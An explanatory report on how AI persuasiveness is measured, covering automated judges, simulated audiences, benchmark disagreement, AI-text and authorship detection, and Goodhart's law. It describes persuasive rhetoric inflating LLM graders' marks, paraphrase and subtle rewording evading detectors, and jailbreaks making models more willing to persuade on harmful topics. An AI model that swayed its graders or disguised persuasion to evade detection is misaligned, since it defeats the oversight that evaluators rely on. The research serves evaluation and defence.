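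Using a stylistic feature as a warning sign of harm relies on a chain: the feature predicts a change in attitude, the change in attitude predicts an action, and the action leads to harm. It is tempting to check each link separately and trust the whole chain if every link looks good, but correlations don't work that way. If r₁ is the correlation between feature and attitude change, and r₂ the correlation between attitude change and action, then the correlation between feature and action can lie anywhere in the range

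r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

Suppose r₁ is 0.77, the 2025 estimate for claims and persuasion across prompts. Even if r₂ is as high as 0.70, the feature's correlation with action could be anything from 0.08 to 0.99. If r₂ is instead 0.18, as in the second petition experiment, the range is −0.49 to 0.77. To know whether a feature predicts action, researchers have to measure both in the same conversations.

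The evidence linking features of an AI system's output to people's attitudes is fairly good for the number of claims when similar models have similar conversations, but poor for tone and readability.

The petition study is the most direct test of whether changes in attitude lead to action, and it found no relationship between the two across prompts and models. But the actions it measured took little effort. Hackenburg and colleagues say future research should test more demanding ones, such as getting vaccinated. Information might matter more for those, because people have more reason to think before they act.

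These experiments provide almost no evidence about the step *from action to harm*. Signing a petition about child poverty harms nobody, and testing harmful actions on volunteers would be unethical. The average effect may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, argues that even a low success rate matters for the most serious criminal topics, and that attempts that seem to fail may still influence vulnerable people not included in the test. If a chatbot talked one user in 10,000 into a serious crime, a million users would commit 100 such crimes, but an experiment with 1,000 people would have about a 90% chance of recording none.

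## Automated judges in place of human audiences

When persuasion is too harmful to test on people, developers can use software instead of volunteers. An automated judge scores a model's text, either by rating it or by simulating a person who hears it. Like a readability formula, the judge needs no human readers once built, but its score can also depend on what the text means.

### How a judge produces a number

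In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) trained a model to score persuasive language, using people's comparisons of texts. They collected short passages from news articles, clickbait posts, charity appeals, presidential debates and ChangeMyView. Language models rewrote each passage to sound more or less persuasive at about the same length. Three people then compared each original with its rewrite. They had to choose the one with more persuasive language, with no option for a tie, and rate the difference as marginal, moderate or heavy.

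Each answer becomes a number from 1 to 3, with a minus sign if it favours the original, and the pair's score is the average. If two people find the rewrite moderately more persuasive and the third finds the original marginally more persuasive, the score is

(2 + 2 − 1) ÷ 3 = 1

A score near zero is ambiguous, because it can mean that the texts hardly differ or that the three people disagreed.

Pauli and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a language model suited to analysing text rather than writing it, on 2,697 scored pairs of texts to predict each pair's score. On pairs held back from training, its predictions correlated with people's scores at 0.85, compared with 0.39 for predictions based only on the difference in length. The model also worked on types of text that the researchers had left out of its training, so people seem to share a sense of what persuasive language looks like, and software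 can learn it.

The task was easier than ranking two good persuaders, though, because the rewriting models were told to create a difference in persuasiveness. But when they were told to make ChangeMyView passages more persuasive, people's choices matched the instruction no better than chance.

A general language model can also act as a judge without special training. An evaluator might ask it to rate a message from 1 to 5 or to choose the better of two. Because the order of the texts can affect its choice, careful evaluators show each pair in both orders and count how often the model picks each text.

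To simulate an audience, the evaluator tells a language model to play a person and asks for that person's opinion before and after the conversation. One method divides the change by the largest change possible. If a simulated reader's support for a claim rises from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale, the persuader scores

(4 − 2) ÷ (5 − 2) = 0.67

### Nine ways to rank fifteen models

Dementaviciute and colleagues tested whether such methods agree. They adapted nine published methods to a common setup and ran them on the same fifteen models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. The last column of the table gives the correlation between each method's ranking of the models and general capability, which they measured with one test of knowledge and reasoning and another of instruction following.

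| Method | What the model has to do | Where the score comes from | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a debatable claim | Simulated reader's opinion | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one argument over another | Judge compares it with GPT-4's version | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade someone to eat less meat | Simulated person's intentions | 0.63 |
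| Rewrite Text | Make a passage more persuasive | Scorer from Pauli and colleagues | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | Get someone to say a secret word unawares | Whether the simulated person says it | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant person into a harmless request | Judge's rating from 1 to 5 | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | Con someone into giving money | Simulated donation | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Convince someone of a falsehood | Simulated reader's answer | −0.57 |
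| Mislead Debate | Argue for a wrong answer in a group | The other models' answers | Not analysed |

Seven different models came first on at least one method. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

To compare two rankings, Dementaviciute and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. The average over all pairs of the eight reliable methods was 0.25. With fifteen models, a correlation of 0.25 means that a model's places in the two rankings typically differ by 5.3 (the square root of the average d²). If the rankings had nothing to do with each other, the typical difference would be 6.1.

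Rankings can also disagree because of random error. To measure this error, the researchers repeatedly split each method's test items into random halves and checked how closely the two halves' rankings of the models agreed. Eight methods had reliabilities between 0.82 and 0.99. Mislead Debate reached only 0.74, so they left it out of most of the analysis. They corrected for the error by dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two methods' reliabilities. This raised the average correlation only to 0.29. Researchers commonly expect about 0.7 from two measures of the same thing, so these methods can't all be measuring the same persuasive ability.

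The average correlation depends on which models are included, and its 95% interval runs from 0.00 to 0.50. Most of the agreement came from ranking the smallest models near the bottom. The average was 0.35 among the ten models run locally, most of them smaller or older. It was 0.00 among the five frontier models, which regulators care about most, though five models are too few for a precise estimate.

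The methods all used GPT-4.1-mini when they needed a simulated audience and GPT-4o when they needed a judge. Sharing these models should have made the rankings more alike, so the original versions of the methods might agree even less.

### Unable or unwilling

Some of the disagreement came from models that declined to take part, because the researchers scored a refusal as zero, the same as a failed attempt. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, and both it and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, refused almost every round of MakeMePay. When the researchers left out refused and empty attempts, the average correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.34, mostly because of these few combinations of model and game.

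That calculation covers only open refusals. In the False Claim test, GPT-5.6-Sol almost never refused openly, but it often corrected the falsehood instead of defending it. If both refusals and corrections count as declining, models declined between 12% of the time (EXAONE-4.0.1-32B, from the Korean company LG) and 84% of the time (Claude Fable 5.1). Models that declined more often tended to rank lower, with a correlation of −0.81.

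If a declined task almost never persuades anyone, then

score ≈ share of tasks attempted × success rate when attempted

GPT-5.6-Sol made a real attempt in 36% of its paragraphs and succeeded in 91% of those, so its final score is 0.36 × 0.91, or about 0.33. A model that declined as rarely as EXAONE and succeeded at the median rate of 63% would score 0.88 × 0.63, or about 0.55. An official who read only the final scores would conclude that the second model was the more dangerous persuader, even though it scored higher only because it declined less often.

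When the researchers scored only the paragraphs that argued for the falsehood, the False Claim ranking followed general capability, and its average correlation with the other methods rose from −0.26 to 0.38. This success rate can still overstate a model's ability, because the model may decline the most blatant falsehoods and argue only for those that are easier to believe. Developers can get closer to measuring ability by testing a model before its final safety training, which outside researchers usually can't do.

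A low score on a manipulation test may therefore show that a model is unwilling to manipulate rather than unable to. Unwillingness is easier to undo than inability. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) measured willingness by itself, using a language model to check each message for an attempt to persuade, whether or not the attempt worked. Many leading models were often willing to try on harmful topics, and jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards) made them more willing. Jailbreaking a model that had scored low only because it refused might produce a very effective persuader.

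### How much of the score is general capability

Subjective Opinion ranked the models almost exactly as the capability tests did, and it resembled that ranking more than it resembled any other persuasion method. Its agreement with Reduce Meat seems to come entirely from capability. If two methods correlate with capability at 0.90 and 0.63 and share nothing else, they should correlate with each other at

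0.90 × 0.63 ≈ 0.57

The actual figure was 0.56. After Dementaviciute and colleagues removed the part of each ranking predictable from capability, average agreement among the eight methods fell from 0.25 to 0.15.

A persuasion ranking that puts the most capable models first may be accurate, since a more capable model may well be more persuasive. But a regulator who learns only that order could have got it from ordinary benchmarks.

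Capability does not help predict manipulation scores either. The five methods that test rational persuasion agreed moderately with one another (0.56), but the three that test manipulation showed almost no agreement with one another (0.03) or with the rest (0.06). This split could be a coincidence, because the researchers tried eighteen ways of grouping the methods and none was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of groupings. If it is real, a regulator can infer almost nothing about a model's score on one manipulation test from its score on another.

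### When judges agree with people

Agreement between methods doesn't show that any of them is right, so judges' choices also need to be compared with people's. Some of these comparisons are encouraging. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026), 288 participants saw pairs of arguments for banning single-use plastics and picked the more persuasive one in each. GPT-5-mini chose the same argument as the majority 72% of the time, while two randomly chosen people agreed 56% of the time.

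These percentages aren't directly comparable, because a majority is easier to match than one person. If 67% of people preferred the more popular argument in every pair, two people would agree 0.67² + 0.33² = 56% of the time, as they did here. A judge that picks the popular argument in 72% of pairs would then match a randomly chosen person

0.72 × 0.67 + 0.28 × 0.33 ≈ 57%

of the time. So GPT-5-mini was about as good as another person at guessing someone's preference, which is barely better than tossing a coin. It could still be useful for comparing averages over many people. The study covered one topic and one judge, however, and it asked people which argument they found more persuasive, not whether either had changed their mind.

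*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du et al., 2026) compared an AI judge's ratings with real changes of mind. The judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, rated how far discussions on ChangeMyView had influenced the original poster. Given one successful and one unsuccessful discussion chosen at random, it would rate the successful one higher 96% of the time.

The transcripts apparently included the poster's own last reply, because the researchers' next test began by removing it. A reply like "I hadn't thought of that, you've changed my mind" reveals the outcome. When a simulated poster wrote the last reply instead, the figure fell to 67%, or 61% if the simulation had no information about the poster's personality and interests. Random guessing would score 50%. The judge was therefore very good at recognising that someone had been persuaded, but much less useful for predicting it from the arguments.

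### Simulated readers and real ones

Simulated audiences do worse still when researchers check them against particular people. On ChangeMyView, models playing the original posters agreed with them only slightly about which replies had persuaded them (Chen and colleagues report kappas, which measure agreement beyond chance, of 0.08 to 0.18). In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), 391 people in the UK read three Reddit comments on each of three topics, such as universal basic income. Six language models then simulated each person, using that person's initial opinion, familiarity with the topic, demographics and personality.

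Five of the six models predicted people's final opinions without systematic bias. Much of this success came from having the initial opinions as input, since most people barely changed their minds. All six models failed when they also had to predict the initial opinions.

The models also couldn't tell which comments a person would find convincing. Pohl and colleagues compared each person's ranking of the three comments with the simulated one, using Kendall's rank correlation:

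τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) ÷ all pairs

The averages for the six models ranged from −0.04 to 0.02, so the simulated rankings were essentially unrelated to the real ones. No judge could have done very well, because people disagreed widely about which comments were best. The simulated readers favoured the same comments even when playing very different people. They also changed their opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. An evaluator who relied on simulated readers could mistake a matter of taste for a clear difference in quality.

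The choice of simulated audience can change which persuader wins. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, competed with a script that offered no arguments and only repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false. When an ordinary language model played the person being persuaded, the script came second out of six. When that model also received an outline of how the person's beliefs were connected, the script came first.

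Moore and colleagues also built a simulator that stores beliefs as probabilities and updates them by fixed rules. The script came last against this simulator. That result seems much more realistic, although nobody tried the script on people. The new simulator isn't clearly a better model of people in other ways. Another language model rated its behaviour as just as humanlike as that of real participants, but the simulator's average error in predicting people's beliefs was 0.143 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly better than the ordinary simulator's 0.145.

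### Sounding persuasive and changing minds

An automated judge can agree with people about which text is persuasive and still fail to predict whose mind will change, partly because these are different questions. Pauli and colleagues define persuasive language as a style of writing that aims to influence the reader, and they count an attempt as persuasion even if it fails. Most people can see that "Act now, before it's too late!" is a stronger attempt to persuade them than "The offer ends on Friday", even if neither sentence leads them to buy anything.

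A reader's reaction also depends on their starting opinion and what they already know, but a trained scorer gives a text the same score for every reader. Simulated audiences are meant to account for these differences, but the results from Pohl and colleagues suggest that they don't yet do it well.

Pauli and colleagues compared texts with nearly the same content, so their scorer mostly learned to recognise differences in wording. In experiments on people, the number of factual claims has predicted attitude change better than wording has. A scorer of this kind could therefore be accurate at its own task and still miss the stronger predictor of attitude change.

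How debaters rank can depend on whether they are judged on persuasiveness or logic. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) used 192 debates on British politics involving 13 people and nine versions of language models. In 9,702 comparisons by human raters, the language models took the top nine places for persuasiveness. They ranked substantially lower when formal rules of debate determined who had won on logic. Neither ranking measures whether anyone changed their mind. An automated judge trained to match the raters would also reward something different from one trained to apply the rules.

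Evaluators shouldn't assume that a model that writes persuasively is also a good judge of what persuades people. In *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Singh, Singla and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of similar tweets that the same company had posted within 45 days of each other. Most models were barely better than chance at picking the tweet that got more likes, but they were much better at writing persuasive tweets. The models were from around 2024, and likes are only a rough sign of persuasion.

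### Rhetoric that raises the mark

Persuasive language can also sway model judges. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Can You Trick the Grader?* using mathematics, where the wording of a solution shouldn't affect its mark. They added persuasive language to wrong solutions without fixing the errors, and had 14 language models grade both versions. All 14 were susceptible, and the added language raised marks by as much as 8% on average. Larger models were not much more resistant, and telling the judges to watch for persuasion only partly helped. The judges were older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the effect on current models may be larger or smaller.

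The researchers could see that the extra marks were undeserved because they knew the mathematical solutions were wrong. Evaluators have no correct answers to check a persuasiveness score against. If a judge gives a high score to a message full of rhetoric, people may also find the message persuasive, or the rhetoric may work only on the judge. An evaluator can't tell which from the score, even if the judge gives the same score every time.

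## What authorship detection shows about disguised style

In most persuasion experiments, nobody tries to make the text look harmless. Authorship research offers much more evidence about disguise, because people have often had reasons to hide who wrote something. *Stylometry*, the statistical study of writing style, has been used to infer hidden facts from texts for longer than any other method.

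### Naming an author from common words

Burrows's Delta, a standard method that John Burrows introduced in 2002, compares how often writers use very common words such as "the" and "of". *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026) explains that writers use these words unconsciously and that the words carry little meaning, so they depend less on the topic than rarer words do. Researchers usually count between 50 and 500 of these common words. Burrows used 150, according to *The Life of Lazarillo de Tormes and of His Machine Learning Adversities* (2016).

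The researcher first calculates how often each word appears in the disputed text and in each candidate's known writing. Each frequency then becomes a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the average for the whole collection:

z = (frequency − average) ÷ standard deviation

Delta is the average absolute difference between the z-scores of the disputed text and those of a candidate. The candidate with the lowest Delta is the most likely author.

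Here is a made-up example with three words and two candidates, in uses per 1,000 words:

| Word | Average | Standard deviation | Disputed text | Author A | Author B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | 60 | 10 | 63 | 70 | 62 |
| of | 30 | 5 | 30 | 32 | 29 |
| but | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 7 |

For "the", the disputed text has a z-score of 0.3 and author A has 1.0, a difference of 0.7. Doing the same for every word gives

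Delta for A = (0.7 + 0.4 + 0.0) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.37

Delta for B = (0.1 + 0.2 + 3.0) ÷ 3 = 1.10

so the method picks author A. Without the z-scores it would have picked B, because the raw differences add up to 9 for A and only 5 for B. Most of A's total comes from "the", which varies a lot between writers anyway. B's fondness for "but" is much more unusual.

Researchers have refined the method since. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) leaves out pronouns and any words that appear in too few of the texts, since these may reflect the story more than the author. *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (Pronin and Kazartsev, 2026) tested new distance measures on English, German, French and Russian literature, and one consistently matched or beat the original. But a method that picks the nearest candidate will always pick someone, even if the real author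 isn't on the list.

### How detectors recognise AI-written text

Detectors of AI-written text usually only have to classify a text as written by a person or a machine. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) sort these detectors into three families in *Style as a Confound*.

The oldest detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and these probabilities determine the text's *perplexity*:

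perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If four words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the perplexity is about 5.6, the same as if each word had been chosen from five or six equally likely options. Language models tend to choose likely words, so low perplexity suggests AI writing.

"Zero-shot" detectors also use these probabilities, but in more elaborate ways, such as comparing the values two language models assign to the same text. Neither approach requires training on examples of human and AI writing.

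Classifiers must learn from large collections of texts labelled as human or AI. Pangram, a commercial detector, is one such classifier, and its makers repeatedly retrain it on the human texts that are hardest for it to classify, according to the research group Epoch AI.

### How well style works when nobody is hiding

In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave leading language models a single text, without web access or a list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. On about 36,000 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the fully AI-written texts, the same share as the AI-text detector Pangram. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one as AI-written and Pangram flagged none.

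Models could often identify the company behind an AI text too. Desai and colleagues collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 identified the right company for almost every text from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 35% of texts from the other eight companies.

Identifying a person is harder because there are so many possible answers. The researchers used 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020. The reviews and the reviewers' names had never been public, so no model could have memorised the answers. Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time.

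It did much better with people whose writing it had probably seen before. On Reddit, it identified 69% of comments by users who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the previous year, but only 2% of comments by users with no such record. Style seems to identify mainly writers who are already familiar, so judging a completely new model by its style would probably be difficult.

The models also used clues other than style. Claude Opus 5.5 could name an author of a new research paper 12% of the time from only five keywords about its topic, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. In journal reviews, Fable 5.2 named 80% of reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who didn't.

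Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, used a more traditional method. They computed features of each text and trained a simple classifier to identify which of eight language models wrote it. The classifier was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) also reported very high accuracy with trained classifiers.

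### What disguise does to accuracy

Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors, in the versions available in June 2026, on passages of about 500 words. When models wrote from a plain request, the detectors missed 0% to 1% of the AI passages. When the models imitated a particular author, the detectors missed 10% to 18%. They missed scientific passages most often, at 24% to 29%. Pangram, one of the detectors, did worst on scientific passages by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, missing 16 out of 33.

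Most imitations were still caught, but this was a mild test with only one kind of disguise. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) reviews work on systems that check whether two texts have the same author. Simple imitation often fails to fool these systems, but more strategic attacks succeeded up to 92% of the time at hiding the author and up to 78% of the time at passing as someone else. Hiding is presumably easier because any style other than the author's own will work.

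Paraphrasing removes some kinds of evidence faster than others. Modarres and colleagues had a language model reword every text, then also stripped out surface cues such as formatting and punctuation. These are the shares of texts that their classifier matched to the right model:

| Features used | Original | Paraphrased | Paraphrased, surface cues removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layout and structure | 52.4% | 48.1% | 23.1% |
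| Choice of words | 80.1% | 68.2% | 53.9% |
| Meaning | 66.0% | 57.8% | 41.9% |
| All features, including grammar | 81.4% | 71.9% | 55.9% |

The classifier that used only layout and structure lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing, while the one that used word choice lost about two fifths. Even the most heavily altered texts could be matched far more often than by chance, but an accuracy of 55.9% would be weak grounds for accusing anyone.

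Desai and colleagues also tested paraphrasing on people's writing. It reduced the share of private peer reviews that Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon could attribute from about 41% to about 15%. For research papers, Opus 5.5's share fell only from 34.7% to 31.4%, probably because a reworded paper still describes the same research.

Content can reveal AI involvement even when a person has written every word. For one set of stories, a model came up with the ideas and people wrote them up in their own words. Fable 5.2 recognised that the ideas came from AI in 98% of the stories, but Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 30%.

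Detectors can recover some of the accuracy they lose. *One pager brief on Pangram Labs* (2026) gives figures from a test on AI text that had been altered to seem human:

| Detector | Ordinary AI text detected | Disguised AI text detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPTZero | 95.6% | 34.5% |
| Binoculars | 94.4% | 29.7% |
| Pangram, baseline | 100% | 73.1% |
| Pangram, version for disguised text | 100% | 93.7% |

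The improved version shows that a disguise works less well once a detector's makers know about it, but not how the detector would do against a disguise they haven't seen. Patrick Traynor, a computer scientist at the University of Florida, and his co-authors are more pessimistic. They argue in a 2026 security conference paper that current detectors are neither effective nor robust.

### False accusations

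A detector can also mistake human writing for AI output. In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English exam. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays but almost none of those by American eighth-graders, according to the reprint in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) notes that one detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays.

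The essays that all seven detectors flagged had especially low perplexity. People with a limited vocabulary tend to use common words, which language models assign a high probability. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them, even though the essays were now partly AI-written.

Park and colleagues show that freely available detectors still have this problem. They ran 13 of them on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT existed. Individual detectors wrongly flagged anywhere from 0.0% to 100% of the manuscripts as AI-written. A low rate doesn't prove that a detector is good, because people wrote all of the manuscripts and a detector that never flags anything would score 0%.

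The researchers also had versions of the same manuscripts that professional human editors had corrected. After editing, one detector, MAGE, flagged 7.6% of the manuscripts, down from 16.7%, but another, LastDE+, flagged 27.3%, up from 19.9%. People wrote both versions, so the detectors were reacting to style rather than origin.

The best commercial detectors wrongly flag far fewer human-written texts. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) tested two of them on applications submitted to an American master's programme before ChatGPT was released. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.8% of applicants and Pangram 0.3%. International applicants and people who had taken English tests were no more likely to be wrongly flagged than others. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from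 before AI writing was common.

A rate of 0.8% still means eight false accusations for every 1,000 honest applicants. The rate also depends on a strict threshold, which reduces false accusations but lets more AI text through. Isley and colleagues counted only essays that GPTZero labelled as AI-written with high confidence. When they included less confident verdicts and essays labelled as a mixture, the false-positive rate per essay rose about tenfold.

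The improvement may not extend to all writers. In Epoch AI's tests, Originality.ai, another commercial detector, wrongly flagged 10% of human-written fiction passages. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes anecdotal reports that both people and detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI writing.

### Disguising persuasion

A regulator's problem is closer to detecting hidden persuasion than to identifying a hidden author. Modzelewski and colleagues tested how well language models detect persuasion in texts by people and by AI. They took 500 persuasive passages from each of three collections: news articles, posts on X by diplomats and officials, and arguments on ChangeMyView.

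Four language models rewrote each passage by paraphrasing it, making its persuasion more intense, or making its persuasion more subtle. They also wrote new persuasive texts from one-sentence summaries. The same four models then acted as detectors, sorting persuasive texts from an equal number of non-persuasive ones.

The researchers measured success with F1, a score that combines precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of flagged texts that are persuasive. *Recall* is the share of persuasive texts that the detector flags.

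F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a detector is run on 500 persuasive and 500 non-persuasive texts, and flags 350 of the persuasive ones and 100 of the others. Its precision is 0.78, its recall 0.70 and its F1 0.74. Now suppose someone disguises the persuasion, and the detector flags only 150 of the persuasive texts and the same 100 others. Precision drops to 0.60, recall to 0.30 and F1 to 0.40.

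Those two F1 scores are what GPT-4.1 Mini got for the original news articles and their subtle versions:

| Detector | Human-written | Paraphrased | Intensified | Written freely | Subtle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

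Averaged across all three English collections and all four detectors, F1 was 9.75% higher than for the human texts when models wrote freely, 5.33% higher when they intensified the persuasion, and 20.42% lower when they made it subtle. These are relative changes, not percentage points. Paraphrasing lowered F1 by only 0.67%, so the other changes can't simply be due to AI having written the text. The same pattern appeared in German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian.

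Modzelewski and colleagues suggest that models overdo the obvious signs of persuasion when they write freely or try to be more persuasive. The texts meant to be more persuasive had more comparative and superlative adverbs than human texts. The subtly persuasive texts had more uses of "might" and relied more on plain statements.

Some of the detectors were weak even before the style was disguised. If half the texts are persuasive, a detector that flags everything has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. On the human ChangeMyView arguments, none of the four detectors scored noticeably higher than that. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score fell the least when the style was disguised, but this may be partly because it flagged most texts whatever their style. All four models are now old, and newer ones may detect subtle persuasion better.

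The study did not measure whether the subtle texts still persuaded readers. Two trained annotators checked 400 of the generated texts and agreed that nearly 98% met the criteria for persuasion, but this shows only that they recognised an attempt to persuade, not that the texts would change a reader's mind. It is therefore unclear whether the detectors missed texts that a covert campaign would use, or texts that had lost their effect and were less of a concern.

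The second possibility is plausible, because the models had instructions to keep the content the same, and content seems to matter more than wording. But testing it would require randomly assigning readers to the original or subtle versions.

### From who wrote a text to what its writer can do

Evidence of who wrote a text may not be evidence of what the writer can do. A model's identity can leave traces in everything it writes, so a soup recipe written by Claude might help identify Claude as the author. The recipe would still reveal very little about how well Claude can persuade voters, because that ability may not show in Claude's writing until someone asks Claude to use it.

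Authorship is also much easier to check than persuasive ability. A company that makes a detector can generate a million AI texts and know the source of each one. When a new disguise appears, the company can produce disguised examples and retrain the detector on them. To retrain a detector of persuasive ability, a regulator would have to measure how persuasive each model is through experiments on people.

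In one respect, though, capability may be harder to hide than authorship. When an anonymous reviewer rewrites a review in a different style, the criticism stays the same and the reviewer is still its author. But disguising a persuasive message may make it less persuasive, especially if the disguise means leaving out facts. The results on authorship are therefore a better guide to what would happen to shallow features, such as confident wording, than to what would happen to the claim count.

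### Sounding like a stronger model

A weak model can look capable by imitating a stronger one, just as a capable model can look harmless by disguising its style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small open models on large numbers of ChatGPT's answers. The results looked impressive at first, with human raters judging about 70% of the imitators' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

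More specific tests showed that the models had learned mostly style:

| | Before imitation | After imitation | ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers with an authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Used a list when ChatGPT did | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Score on factual questions, smaller model | 17 | 10 | 31 |
| Score on factual questions, larger model | 20 | 15 | 31 |

The figures for ChatGPT's style come from comparing two sets of its answers. The imitators' style had become almost as similar to ChatGPT's as those two sets were to each other, but the imitators had become worse at answering factual questions. Anyone who judged them by their tone would have overestimated them, as the raters did.

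Imitation did transfer some ability when the training data was narrow enough. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the models only on ChatGPT's answers to factual questions, the scores rose to 22 and 27. The broad training data covered too little of any one subject to transfer ChatGPT's knowledge to the models.

Later work has found that training a model to copy a stronger one, known as *distillation*, can pass on much more than style. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) studied a model trained on the written reasoning of another model, DeepSeek R1. It picked up R1's characteristic words, and this kind of training could beat reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student model that imitated a stronger model's responses averaged 55.4 on long tasks it had to do alone, compared with 47.5 for a version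 without distillation. The full method, which scores the student's own attempts using the stronger model's advice as a reference, averaged 59.8.

*Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) reports that distilled models copied their teachers' long-winded reasoning but not the strategy behind it. After distillation, the models needed about 2.4 times as much text per correct answer as before.

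A student model that sounds like its teacher may have gained a lot of the teacher's ability or hardly any. The resemblance is rarely perfect. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) found that distillation made students harder to tell apart from their teachers. Modarres and colleagues could still distinguish three students from their teachers with 75% to 99.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. But telling two models apart doesn't show which one is more capable, or by how much.

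An evaluator who identified a model from its writing could look up how persuasive it was in earlier tests. This would require identifying the exact model, because two models from the same company can differ greatly in ability. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same company.

In a more misleading mistake, Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Fable 5.2 had correctly attributed 93% and 77% of the texts by the two previous Kimi versions to Moonshot. Anthropic has reported that Moonshot trained models on Claude's output, which would explain the resemblance. An official who relied on the shortcut would have credited Kimi K3 with a Claude model's test results, regardless of how persuasive Kimi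 K3 was.

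## How optimisation separates a proxy from its target

Someone who rewrites a text to hide its author is trying to break the link between style and authorship. The link between a feature and its target can also break without any intent to deceive, when people start choosing texts or models by that feature. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The popular version, known as *Goodhart's law*, is that a measure stops working well once people start aiming for it.

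Goodhart's law doesn't explain why a measure fails or how badly. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms of failure, each of which could affect a persuasion marker.

### Four ways a persuasion marker can fail

In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy equals the target plus noise, so picking the highest score also selects for noise. Suppose an evaluator ranks 50 models by claims per conversation and treats the top one as the most persuasive. That model is probably persuasive, but it probably also had some luck, such as talkative participants who kept asking for more facts. Its persuasive effect will usually be less exceptional than its claim count. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing basketball players by height alone, and describes it as the easiest variant to deal with. An evaluator who knows how noisy the score is can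 lower their estimate of the top model's persuasiveness to account for it.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy beyond the range in which its relationship to the target has been observed. AI systems that made about 37 claims per conversation were more persuasive than people who made a handful. Nobody has tested whether this pattern holds at 400 claims, and most readers would presumably give up if a developer trained a model to make that many. An evaluator can't correct for this by expecting slightly less persuasion, because the existing data don't show where the pattern ends.

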